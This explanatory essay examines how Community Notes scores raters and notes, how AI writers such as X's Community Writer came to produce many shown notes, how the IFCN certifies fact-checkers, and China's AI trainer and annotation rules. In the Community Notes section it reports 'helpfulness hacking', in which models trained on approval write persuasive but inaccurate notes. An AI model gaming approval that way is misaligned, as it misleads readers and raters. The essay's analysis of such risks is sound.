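Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, relies on volunteers whose knowledge nobody has tested, whereas Forum AI relies on its experts' reputations. The volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and they rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Twitter, as X was then called, started the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. One reason, according to its designers in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, was that many people didn't want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. Meta has since replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system.

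Since September 2025, AI models have written many of the notes. The raters are unpaid, unlike Google's, and they now decide whether large numbers of AI-written factual claims reach the public.

### How a rater earns standing

To join Community Notes, people need a verified phone number, a clean record on X and an account at least six months old, according to Mohammadi et al. (2026). R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that X's public data listed about 1.4 million participants by March 2026.

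New members can rate notes immediately but have to earn the ability to write them. Each rating that matches a note's eventual status raises a score called Rating Impact, and each mismatch lowers it. Twitter announced in 2022 that the score starts at zero and that members can write notes once it reaches five. Writers lose that ability if at least three of their last five notes end up with Not Helpful status.

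Another score determines whether a rater's votes count in full. The main algorithm scores notes in two rounds, and the second leaves out raters with poor records. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula:

rater's score = (matches − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) ÷ valid ratings

A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the result was known, so nobody can build a record by copying old results. A valid rating that agreed with the note's final status counts as a match. Raters need at least ten ratings and a score of 0.66, so someone with 12 valid ratings needs eight matches. Rating one clearly abusive note as helpful cancels ten matches.

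These records resemble those an employer can build with gold questions, except that the other raters' verdict serves as the answer key. A rater who correctly defends a note that the others reject loses standing. Notes that never get a verdict don't count, and many of those are disputed, so a record mostly shows how someone rates the easier cases.

### The scoring model

*Birdwatch* (2022), a paper by the system's designers, set out the model that scores the notes:

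predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean reflects how readily raters call notes helpful, and leniency is how much more generous one rater is than the rest. A rater's viewpoint is a position on a scale, which the algorithm infers from the person's past ratings because X doesn't ask about anyone's politics. A note's viewpoint shows which end of the scale it appeals to. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their viewpoints is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note's helpfulness is the appeal that the other terms can't explain.

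The algorithm sets all these numbers together so that the predicted ratings come as close as possible to the real ones, with a penalty for large values. The penalty holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, and every rater has average leniency and belongs to either a red camp with a viewpoint of +1 or a blue camp with a viewpoint of −1. Two notes each get ratings from ten people, eight of whom find the note helpful.

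| | Red raters who found it helpful | Blue raters who found it helpful | Average rating | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

For Note A, the model has to predict 1 for red raters and 0 for blue ones. Ignoring the penalty, it can do this only with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a note viewpoint of 0.5, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. For Note B, the best prediction is 0.8 for both camps, which gives a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that X shows notes with a helpfulness of at least 0.40, so only Note B appears. Note A's average rating was as high as Note B's because most of its raters came from the camp it pleased.

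Notes that score below −0.05 become "Not Helpful", and the rest stay under "Needs More Ratings". Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that once the model has adjusted for viewpoint and leniency, every rater it includes has equal influence on a note's score.

X has added other safeguards. A note that qualifies still waits at least 30 minutes while more ratings come in, and up to three hours if a statistical model predicts that it will lose its status. Since March 2025 the prediction has also depended on whether the ratings arrived in a burst, according to Community Notes. Raters can also tag a note as incorrect. If the tag is surprisingly common among raters who were predicted not to use it, the note needs a higher score to appear or can't appear at all (Community Notes, 2025). This safeguard comes closest to testing accuracy,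 but it still depends on raters noticing the mistake.

The same documentation describes separate models for certain topics. These models include raters with poor records because filtering them out would leave too few ratings.

### AI note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed the arrangement X now uses, in which both people and AI models write notes but only people rate them. Several of its authors worked for Community Notes.

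In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe how an AI writer qualifies. It is judged on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. A small language model also predicts whether raters would find the notes helpful. None of these tests checks whether the linked page supports the note. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, five failed the prediction test, 28 never finished or never published, and 32 went on to publish notes.

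After that, the raters' verdicts determine how many notes an AI writer may publish each day. X subtracts the number of the writer's notes rated Not Helpful from the number rated Helpful, then divides by the total. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

AI writers quickly became a large part of the system. R Street Institute found that they wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that X showed 18.0% of their notes compared with 8.9% of those by people. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes, according to Indicator. In June, one AI writer, SpaceXAI's own Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that X showed while using 22% of the ratings. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than before AI writers arrived.

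People still cover subjects that the models miss. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 30% had no AI proposal at all.

Community Writer selects for raters' approval at every stage, so the AI writers' higher success rate doesn't show that their notes are more accurate. One model picks posts that are likely to get a helpful note. A version of Grok, trained on past ratings, drafts the notes, and other models discard drafts that raters would probably dislike. In the largest feed, Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts in June and submitted notes for 8,981. It then tracks the ratings and can withdraw a note after only three ratings if the note seems likely to fail. AI models choose most of the notes that people rate, though people still decide which notes the public sees.

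Li and colleagues warned about "helpfulness hacking", in which models learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. Wen found the same problem in experiments with models trained on approval. Community Writer partly protects against it by having its models search the web before writing. If a note says a picture comes from another event, a filter also checks that the cited source shows exactly the same picture. Li and colleagues also suggested helping raters by having two AI models argue for and against a note. Jain's results suggest that showing raters the evidence would be safer than showing them a model's verdict.

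### Agreement across camps and accuracy

Agreement between opposing political camps is better evidence of truth than agreement within one camp. Raters from the two camps have opposite biases, so partisanship probably doesn't explain why both approve a note. In Goldman's terms, the second camp's endorsement adds evidence because it doesn't simply copy the first.

But the camps can share mistakes that have nothing to do with politics, such as believing a convincing fake photograph or an outdated statistic. In the example, a false note that all ten raters believed and found helpful would score 0.7, the highest possible score. A true note that one camp dislikes could score 0.2, as Note A did, and never appear.

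The best-known accuracy figure comes from Matthew Allen and colleagues, who examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines for the medical journal JAMA in 2024. According to Miller and colleagues, they found 97% of the notes entirely accurate. This is strong evidence that people without credentials can write accurate notes on a subject with plenty of published research. It is weaker evidence for the accuracy of notes on breaking news or elections, and the study appeared before AI writers joined. Columbia Journalism Review later found many AI notes that were inaccurate or missed crucial context.

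Much of the other research can't settle the matter because it measures helpfulness rather than accuracy. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), ten outsiders rated each of 160 notes for helpfulness. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), which studies AI drafts that people help to revise, compares notes by the algorithm's own helpfulness score. Checking a random sample of shown notes against their sources would provide the missing figure.

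### Delay and notes that never appear

Most notes never get a verdict. R Street Institute found that 68.5% of the human notes with a verdict were rated helpful, and X showed 8.9% of all human notes, so about 13% can have received a verdict. The same calculation gives about 20% for AI notes.

Many notes get no verdict because too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes left without a verdict in June 2026 had fewer than the ten ratings a note generally needs to appear. The other 46% had enough ratings but not enough agreement. Most raters supported some of these notes, but the algorithm blocked them because that support came mostly from one side. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in simulations that the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of genuinely helpful notes (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*).

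X was especially unlikely to show human-written notes about politics. It showed 5.7% of them, compared with 11.2% of those about celebrities and entertainment. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, whose author runs an AI note writer for election rumors, also reports that accuracy and neutral wording did not guarantee that a correction would be published.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard reviewed 189 posts on X that repeated false election claims from its database. Only 13 had a visible note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). One of the others had gone more than seven months without a note. The count doesn't measure how often raters rejected a good note or how often nobody wrote one, and it depends on which claims NewsGuard chose. Still, a reader who relied on notes to identify election falsehoods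 would have missed most of these.

When notes do get a verdict, the median wait is about six hours, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Notes that appear within 12 hours of a post cut its reposts by about half, while those that appear after 48 hours cut them by less than 10%, according to research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues. The wait starts when somebody submits the note, so a note that waits six hours appears within the 12 hours only if it is submitted in the post's first six. In June the typical post was already about three hours old when it entered the largest feed for AI writers, and about ten hours old when it reached the smallest, which requires more requests from users.

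### Partisan raters and pressure to conform

*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of contributors supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings and is substantially more polarized than contributors overall. The viewpoint term can correct for some of this, but it can't make up for the missing ratings of people who never look at a note.

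Judging raters by the outcome may also change how they vote. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after Rating Impact began in September 2022. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note fit a rater's viewpoint and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters on the less common side of the viewpoint scale moved towards the majority. They also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes, a drop of 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

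The researchers think people began to vote for the outcome they expected, to protect their standing. The weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that people became fairer, which is what X would want. But greater fairness doesn't explain why raters in the minority turned away from controversial notes, which most need ratings from both sides. Rating Impact may not have caused all the changes, because Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October.

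Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to raters whose votes are predictable once the model knows their viewpoint and leniency, even if they often disagree with the result. Goyal and colleagues object to treating consistency as a sign of quality, because a committed partisan can be consistent too. They would remove the effect of viewpoint and then favor raters whose remaining judgments track the notes' estimated quality. In their tests on high-traffic notes, this matched the current model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. Because no independent answer key exists, they measured accuracy as closeness to the score a note would get from a very large number of ratings. Their method would make the verdicts faster and steadier, but it can't correct a mistake that good raters share.

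### Coordinated voting

A camp that can't easily get its own notes shown can still block other people's. If all five blue raters in the example rated Note B unhelpful, the model would have to predict 0.8 for red raters and 0 for blue ones, and the note's helpfulness score would fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

People do organize votes against notes. Columbia Journalism Review reports that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found one such appeal on Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. The channel asked its subscribers to rate as not helpful a note that refuted its claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had reached helpful status in about three hours, and lost it after about a day. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, though notes can also lose their status through ordinary ratings. The researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel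 and another.

New accounts are a particular weakness. Goyal and colleagues explain that the algorithm treats a rater as neutral until it has enough ratings to estimate a viewpoint. Suppose Note A's eight supporters were secretly red but still had a viewpoint of 0. The algorithm could no longer attribute their support to politics, so Note A's score would rise from 0.2 to 0.7 and X would show it. The accounts would first need ten ratings and a good enough record, but they could get both by rating uncontroversial notes, which reveal little about a rater's viewpoint. The check for bursts might then delay the note by up to three hours, but it wouldn't stop a group that spread out its votes.

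### The designers' reply

Li and colleagues argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that the growing number of AI-written notes on X shows that "people clearly value" them. Miller and colleagues write that Community Writer uses the same public interface and must meet the same requirements as other AI writers.

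The reply answers the charge that X picks the winning notes, because X publishes its algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the scoring and look for favoritism. They can't do this with Google's raters or Forum AI's judges. But X also wrote the algorithm, set the threshold and decides whose ratings to leave out. It also has far more influence over what the notes say than it had when volunteers wrote them all, because Community Writer now produces about half of the notes shown.

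Coleman's evidence is also about approval rather than accuracy. Li and colleagues make the more modest claim that the system can show where people with different views agree without enforcing a "singular truth". Most readers who see a note under a post will still take it as a correction.

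## The International Fact-Checking Network's certification of fact-checkers

Full Fact, which tested chatbots against its own fact checks, holds a certificate from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), according to its *International networks*. The IFCN belongs to the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school. It certifies organisations that meet its Code of Principles and calls them signatories.

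The certificate owes much of its importance to Facebook. When the IFCN introduced the Code in 2016, 35 organisations from 27 countries signed it at once. That December, Facebook announced that it would rely on the Code for its new fact-checking program. The next month the IFCN brought in outside assessors to check whether signatories followed the Code (Orsek and Ozsoy, 2020, *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020*). By 2025 the Code had 182 signatories, according to *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*.

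### How an organisation gets certified

An applicant must be a legally registered organisation, or a distinct team within one, that regularly publishes non-partisan checks of claims that matter to the public. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* excludes any organisation if a state, a political party or a politician controls its editorial work. An applicant may accept government funding if the assessor finds that it gives the government no editorial influence.

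Under rules that took effect in April 2020, applicants must also have published an average of one fact check a week for six months (about 26 in total), or for a year if their country already has five signatories. At least 75% of the fact checks must concern matters that could affect people's welfare.

The application then covers 31 criteria, most of them grouped under five principles.

| Principle | Examples of what an applicant must do |
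|---|---|
| Non-partisanship | Apply the same standard of evidence whoever made the claim, and avoid concentrating unduly on one side |
| Sources | Link to the evidence so that readers can repeat the work, and check key points against more than one source where possible |
| Funding and organisation | Name every source that supplied 5% or more of last year's revenue, and say who has editorial control |
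| Methodology | Publish the method, and set out evidence for and against each claim |
| Corrections | Publish a corrections policy, follow it, and try to make sure readers see the corrected version |

The IFCN charges $200 to apply and pays an outside assessor $350 to examine the evidence. Assessors are journalism professors, researchers or media consultants who know the applicant's country or region. They record a finding for each criterion, and the IFCN publishes the evidence and findings if the application succeeds. In 2018, for example, the Irish news site The Journal gave its company registration number to prove that it was a legal organisation, and the assessor marked it "fully compliant".

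For many of the criteria, the assessor only has to check whether the applicant's website has a page on its funding, staff or corrections policy. Others require the assessor to read the fact checks. In 2020 the IFCN was introducing random samples for this purpose, which should make it harder for applicants to show only their best work. An assessor who reads a sample may well notice a verdict that rests on one weak source, but the criteria don't require the assessor to research the claim again and decide whether the verdict was right.

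The assessor can ask for changes before recommending approval or rejection. In 2020 the IFCN accepted 81 applications, 58 of them renewals, and rejected more than 15. Rejected applicants typically had no legal registration, had published too few fact checks or too few on public matters, had links to a state or party, or gave inadequate sources. An applicant can appeal if it thinks the assessor ignored or misrepresented evidence. It can also apply again and get a different assessor.

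Signatories originally had to repeat the process every year. Those that have renewed five times now do so every two years, which leaves assessors more time for new applicants.

Between renewals, the IFCN learns of problems largely through complaints. Its *Complaints Policy* covers only breaches of the Code, so readers who think a verdict is wrong have to take it up with the signatory or a press regulator. The IFCN discusses minor breaches with the signatory in private and issues a public statement about more serious ones. It can also suspend a signatory while it investigates or while the signatory fixes the problem. Read literally, the policy allows the IFCN to withdraw the certificate only if the violation is very serious, the signatory deliberately hid required information when it applied, and the two sides can't agree on a remedy. An organisation that loses its certificate can't reapply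 for two years.

### Who votes, and who checks the IFCN

Fact-checkers make the final decision on applications. According to the IFCN's *The advisory board*, the board has 20 members, 16 of them from signatories. Up to four are independent, but they can't vote on applications. Poynter (2018) accurately called the Code a "transparency certification created by and for fact-checking organizations".

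Fact-checkers know what good fact-checking looks like, and members don't vote on their own organisations. The arrangement still has the weakness Goldman saw in credentials, that established experts admit people who share their assumptions. The voting threshold is also low. An applicant needs six votes, which was a majority of the 11 members who could vote in 2020 but is only 37.5% of 16 voters.

The IFCN has other ties to the organisations it judges. The IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) shows that it gave money or other support to 53.3% of those that answered the question. It also campaigns on fact-checkers' behalf, and in 2020 it certified MediaWise, which, like the IFCN, belongs to Poynter. Its funders have included Meta (Facebook's parent company), Google and the US State Department, according to the *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement*. A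 certifier that funds and defends its signatories has reasons to avoid finding serious faults in them, though none of this proves that the IFCN has favoured anyone. Publishing the assessor's findings helps outsiders look for favouritism.

The IFCN says it can't be a signatory of its own Code because it doesn't publish fact checks. It publishes a transparency report instead. Being a signatory would show little about how fairly it certifies others, because the Code tests how well an organisation checks claims. Accreditation is the usual way to test a certifier's fairness.

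### Two assessors in Europe

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) runs a similar scheme. Its assessors have the same kinds of background as the IFCN's, and its *Code of Standards* likewise requires members to publish their method and treat equivalent claims equally. The full *European Code of Standards for Independent Fact-Checking Organisations* also lists best practices that assessors evaluate but members don't have to adopt.

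The main difference is in how applications are assessed. Two assessors rate each European application separately, whereas the IFCN normally pays one assessor. According to Full Fact, the European evaluation is blind, a governance body makes the decision, and members go through a review every two years.

A second assessor can show where the standard is unclear. In the Serbian fact-checker Istinomer's application, published in the EFCSN's *Verified Members* (2023), one assessor marked an answer compliant while the other wanted more information. A single assessor would not have revealed that qualified people could read the evidence differently. If the EFCSN counted such differences across all its applications, it could report inter-rater agreement for each criterion.

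The European scheme also doesn't re-decide verdicts, and critics can use the disclosures it requires against its members. In October 2026, Albanian media outlets used the published financial accounts of Faktoje, a member that the IFCN first certified in 2020, to question its independence. The EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026) calls this a coordinated campaign that took the figures out of context. Faktoje links the criticism to its work for Meta and its recent coverage of protests. Readers need such disclosures to judge a fact-checker's interests, but an organisation that hides its funding avoids this kind of attack.

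### How often fact-checkers agree

Certifying methods makes sense if organisations with good methods usually reach the right verdicts. Researchers have tested the weaker claim that these organisations usually reach the same verdicts.

The political scientist Chloe Lim compared two American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker, in her 2018 article *Checking how fact-checkers check*. The two overlapped on only about one statement in ten. On those statements, their ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which Lim considered well below what social scientists should accept.

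Sian Lee and colleagues got a much more favorable result in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in 2023. They collected 22,349 articles by PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checker, and found 749 claims that both had checked. The two gave different ratings to about 30% of these claims. Almost all of the differences were small, such as "false" versus "mostly false", or arose because the two had checked slightly different versions of a claim or done so at different times. After the researchers adjusted for this, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

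The two results differ partly because the researchers measured agreement differently. Lim treated the ratings as points on a scale and measured how reliably the two organisations picked the same point, while Lee and colleagues checked whether the verdicts contradicted each other. Lim also studied politicians' statements, which are often partly true, whereas Snopes checks many rumors and fake pictures, which are easier to call false. So fact-checkers probably agree on whether a claim is broadly true, but much less on exactly how misleading a politician was. The finer distinction matters if a platform punishes "false" more heavily than "half true".

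Neither study provides much evidence about which claims fact-checkers choose. The 749 matches account for about 1,500 articles, or 7% of the total. Two organisations could agree on every claim they both checked even if one mostly checked Republicans and the other mostly checked Democrats.

The studies also don't isolate the effect of certification, because neither compared fact-checkers with and without a certificate. Even that comparison would be misleading if better organisations were more likely to apply. In a stronger test, outside researchers would regrade a random sample of each applicant's verdicts from before and after it applied, without knowing who wrote them. If accuracy rose more among organisations that passed than among similar ones still waiting for a decision, certification would be a likely cause. In December 2020, 21 first-time applicants were waiting, enough to make such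 a test conceivable.

### How Meta made the certificate valuable

The IFCN's *Commit to transparency* describes the certificate as "necessary, but not sufficient" for joining Facebook's fact-checking program. Certified organisations rate posts that may be false, and Meta then decides what to do about them. It can show a post to fewer people, attach context or notify those who shared it, according to la diaria's *LatamChequea pide a Meta que no reemplace la verificación independiente*.

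Meta pays for this work. In 2024 its program supplied an average of 45.5% of revenue among the organisations in the IFCN's survey, so losing the certificate could cost a fact-checker much of its income. The code began as a voluntary promise but had become a requirement for selling to Meta, the main buyer in a large market.

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would replace fact-checkers with user-written notes similar to X's Community Notes, starting in the United States. Boursorama's *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine* reports that he said the existing system produced too many errors and too much censorship. He also called fact-checkers too politically biased.

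The IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, replied that fact-checkers had never censored or removed posts and had only added information. That was true of their own actions, but Meta used their ratings to reduce how many people saw a post. Meta had chosen this penalty and could have dropped it while keeping the ratings.

The certificate did little to answer Zuckerberg's charge of too many errors, because the assessment doesn't measure how often a signatory is wrong. The assessment offers more evidence on bias, since assessors look at whether an organisation concentrates on one side, but they still have to decide how much concentration is too much. Parties rarely make equal numbers of checkable claims, so the Code tells fact-checkers to choose claims mainly by reach and importance. A fact-checker that follows this rule may criticise one party far more often than another, and supporters of the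 more criticised party can cite the count as proof of bias.

Signatories lost money without breaking the Code. The average share of revenue that fact-checking organisations got from Meta fell to 34.3% in 2025. Of the organisations surveyed, 45.3% reported lower revenue and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Thirty fact-checking outlets closed that year and ten opened, according to PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*. The end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, also cut media funding in many countries, so Meta's decision doesn't explain all of the losses.

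The program continued outside the United States, and 56.2% of the surveyed organisations still took part in 2025. In September 2026 Meta began testing user notes in 16 Latin American countries and said it hoped they would become the new standard on its platforms. Fourteen organisations in the region belong to the fact-checking program. Meta argues that notes in the United States have outnumbered the fact checks and often appear faster. Holan replied that notes alone are not enough against dangerous misinformation.

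LatamChequea, a network of 47 Latin American fact-checkers, adds that Meta has published no evidence that its notes work. The network's members have a financial interest in the matter, but Meta's own Oversight Board warned in March 2026 that cutting fact-checkers' funding would leave note writers with fewer reliable sources. The board found that fact-checkers are among the sources that notes cite most often.

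### US visas

Having worked as a fact-checker also became a possible obstacle to entering the United States. On 2 December 2025 the State Department sent its missions a memo about H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Michigan Public's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* (2025) reports that the department told staff to reject applicants who had worked on fact-checking, content moderation or other activities that the administration considers censorship.

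The government has acknowledged the memo but never released it, and the quoted passages leave some doubt about how broadly it applied. Officers were to search applicants' CVs and LinkedIn profiles for work in these fields. According to the Reuters account in VERA Files' *IFCN statement on U.S. visa restrictions targeting fact-checkers* (2025), they were to seek a refusal if they found evidence that an applicant was "responsible for, or complicit in," censorship of protected expression in the United States. Under that wording, fact-checking experience alone might not be enough for a refusal. But the memo listed fact-checking among the kinds of work to investigate for censorship, and left officers to decide whether an applicant's fact-checking counted as censorship. The reported passages include no exemption for fact-checkers certified as non-partisan.

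The IFCN replied that fact-checking is journalism, which the First Amendment protects, and that its signatories "do not remove content from the internet." It also defended content moderators, whose work includes protecting children and preventing fraud.

Three weeks after the memo, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five people from the United States for what he called organised efforts to make American platforms suppress American viewpoints. They were a former European commissioner, the heads of two groups that study online hate and disinformation, and two leaders of a German charity for victims of online abuse. None was barred for running the kind of fact-checking newsroom the IFCN certifies.

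The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include fact-checkers, sued in March 2026. On 14 July a federal judge suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it likely violates the First Amendment by burdening speech because of its viewpoint (*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio*, US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). Some of the coalition's foreign members had already narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public. On 4 November the court granted the coalition's request to clarify that the suspension covered a further paragraph, according to the docket in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

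Fact-checkers outside the United States also face pressure. In the IFCN's survey of early 2026, 29.2% of organisations reported pressure, restrictions or interference from government authorities during the previous year, and 20.4% had faced legal action over their journalism. At the IFCN's conference that June, Holan said fact-checkers had faced accusations of bias "even when we made every effort to be fair and nonpartisan".

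### Why critics call the IFCN an arbiter

Many people who complain to the IFCN want it to rule on individual claims, which it doesn't do. Between April and December 2020 it received 167 complaints about 11 signatories and judged only 14 relevant to the Code. Many came from a single source attacking one signatory. Most of the complaints concerned individual fact checks that signatories had submitted to Facebook's program.

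The IFCN told publishers who complained about ratings, in effect, that it did not handle such complaints. Facebook's appeals process left publishers to argue with the fact-checkers who had rated their posts. Facebook and the fact-checkers could each hold the other responsible, because Facebook chose the penalty but an independent organisation supplied the rating. The IFCN had decided which organisations could supply ratings, but it took no responsibility for individual ratings. A publisher who had lost readers over a rating could reasonably see the IFCN as part of a system for deciding what was true.

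People may also read more into the certificate than the assessment supports. Suppose two organisations each publish 100 well-sourced fact checks a year, and one gets five verdicts wrong while the other gets 20 wrong. If both correct the mistakes that readers prove to them, both could meet all 31 criteria, and Meta would have had no reason to prefer the first based on their certificates. A new reporter works under the organisation's certificate from the first day without passing any test.

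The Code is also limited to checks of statements by public figures and institutions, and of other widely circulated claims, so it may not cover checks of a chatbot's answer to one person. Full Fact's certificate is a reason to trust how it handles evidence and corrections, but the IFCN didn't assess whether its reporters grade AI answers consistently.

The IFCN could measure accuracy by having outsiders regrade a sample of each signatory's verdicts. It would then have to decide, or appoint someone to decide, which verdicts were true, and it would find it much harder to deny the charge that it is an arbiter. Regrading only verdicts on claims that a later event or an official record has settled would reduce this problem, but it would leave out many of the disputed political claims that lead people to accuse fact-checkers of bias.

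## China's certificates for AI trainers and rules for annotators

The IFCN certifies organisations, but in China an individual can earn a vocational certificate as an "artificial intelligence trainer", an occupation the government recognised in 2020. A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how companies should train, test and supervise annotators, the people who write and rate the answers that generative AI models learn from. The standard does not mention the certificate, so a certified trainer still has to pass the employer's test.

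### The AI trainer certificate

AI trainers label data, optimise algorithms and maintain AI systems, according to China Daily's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026). Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026) reports that China's labour ministry writes national standards for new occupations to guide teaching and assessment. Local bodies hold the exams.

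One such body is the Shanghai AI Industry Association. Its notice for the 2026 exams covers the lower three of the certificate's five levels, from level 5 (the lowest) to level 3. Candidates must be at least 16 and meet the eligibility conditions for their level. They take a theory test and a practical test on the same day, and anyone who fails one part has two years to retake it. The association voids the results of people who send a substitute and bars them for two to five years. Outlier can't be as sure who is working on an account, though the association checks identity only on the day of the exam.

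People took the Shanghai assessment 16,300 times in 2025, and 10,900 earned a certificate, or about 67% of attempts, according to People's Daily. China Daily calls the 16,300 "participants", but the People's Daily figure counts attempts. If 2,000 of the attempts were resits, for example, 14,300 people would have taken the assessment and about 76% of them would have passed.

This is certification in the full sense, because a body other than the employer vouches for the person. However, the association may not be entirely independent, because it seems to help train the people it examines. Its secretary-general, Zhong Junhao, told People's Daily that "our training content" has to change quickly to keep up with the technology. The exam notice mentions no retest for people who already hold a certificate, although Zhong stresses how quickly their knowledge goes out of date.

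### How much of the test concerns factual accuracy

The clearest public breakdown of an AI trainer's skills is Shenzhen's technical document for its 2026 AI trainer contest, which gives the points for every task. The certificate exam is separate and may use different weights, but both cover the same occupation.

The practical round has 100 points. Contestants can earn 45 by photographing screwdrivers, drawing outlines around them and turning the results into a dataset. They can earn another 35 by training a model to find screwdrivers in pictures. The last 20 are for building a chatbot that answers new employees' questions from a staff handbook. Two of those points depend on whether the chatbot's answers are accurate, and two more on whether it retrieves the right passages.

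Even these four points mostly reward people for building an accurate chatbot rather than for noticing when one is wrong. The contest's closest task to evaluation is asking the chatbot at least five questions and recording its answers. The handbook supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to decide which source to trust.

The theory round gives 35% of its marks to model training, 30% to system design, 20% to collecting and improving business data, and 15% to ethics, computing and law. About 70% of its questions come from a bank of 500 that the organisers publish in advance, which rewards memorising.

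The organisers have three judges score each practical module independently. If their scores for a contestant differ by five points or more, the judges discuss the case and report to the chief judge. Contestants face no comparable test of how consistently they judge AI answers.

Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, has a separate exam for data annotation. The exam specification gives 60% of the theory marks to annotation and machine learning, including quality checks. The image tasks include drawing boxes around pedestrians, number plates and cells. An examiner can see whether a box fits by looking at the picture, but checking an AI answer about a drug dose takes a reliable source and the knowledge to read it.

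On this evidence, factual accuracy probably makes up a few percent of what an AI trainer has to demonstrate. An employer who wants someone to check AI answers should treat the certificate as evidence of technical skill.

Some people who earn the AI trainer certificate don't work as evaluators. Beijing Review (2025) describes Huang Shuoning, an investment worker with a senior certificate who uses AI to write reports and predict market trends. A certificate this broad suits the government's plans for the data labeling industry. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the National Development and Reform Commission's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of the Data Labeling Industry*. CSET concludes that the government wants a high-tech industry of highly educated workers rather than one that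 relies on many badly paid annotators with little schooling.

### Permission to annotate

The annotation standard covers work much closer to an evaluator's. China's standards authorities published a draft for comment in April 2024, which CSET translated as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). They issued the final version, *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), a year later.

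Under both versions, an annotator goes through five steps:

1. The company that orders or organises the work trains the annotator in its rules, its tools, data security and typical safety risks.
2. The annotator takes an assessment, and the company keeps a record of it.
3. Those who pass get permission to annotate.
4. The company trains and assesses them again from time to time.
5. It suspends or withdraws permission from those who fail.

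This is more than most of the employers and researchers in earlier sections do. GlobalLogic's raters have described no regular retest, and the European broadcasters' journalists started work after a briefing. A regular retest would also catch people whose work has worsened since they were hired.

However, the standard sets no pass mark or minimum length for the assessment and does not require gold questions. One company could demand 95% on 200 difficult items while another asked five easy questions, and annotators who passed either test would be qualified under the standard. Because the employer or its customer sets the test, this is a qualification rather than a certification.

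In the draft, the assessment covers understanding the annotation rules, using the tools, recognising safety risks and managing data securely. The final version adds knowledge of the relevant laws. Neither list includes telling a true answer from a false one. A company can test this under "understanding the rules", since its rules have to cover accuracy, but it can also approve someone who has never had to find a factual error.

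### Annotator, reviewer, arbitrator and supervisor

The standard divides the work among four roles. An annotator writes or labels the answer, and a reviewer checks it. If annotators disagree or someone disputes the result, an arbitrator makes the final decision and keeps a record. A supervisor spot-checks all of them and watches for leaks and other security problems.

Under the draft, "the same person shall not perform multiple roles in the same annotation task," so a disputed item under supervision would have needed at least four people. The final version only requires the annotator and the reviewer to be different people. Read literally, it lets annotators settle disputes about their own work.

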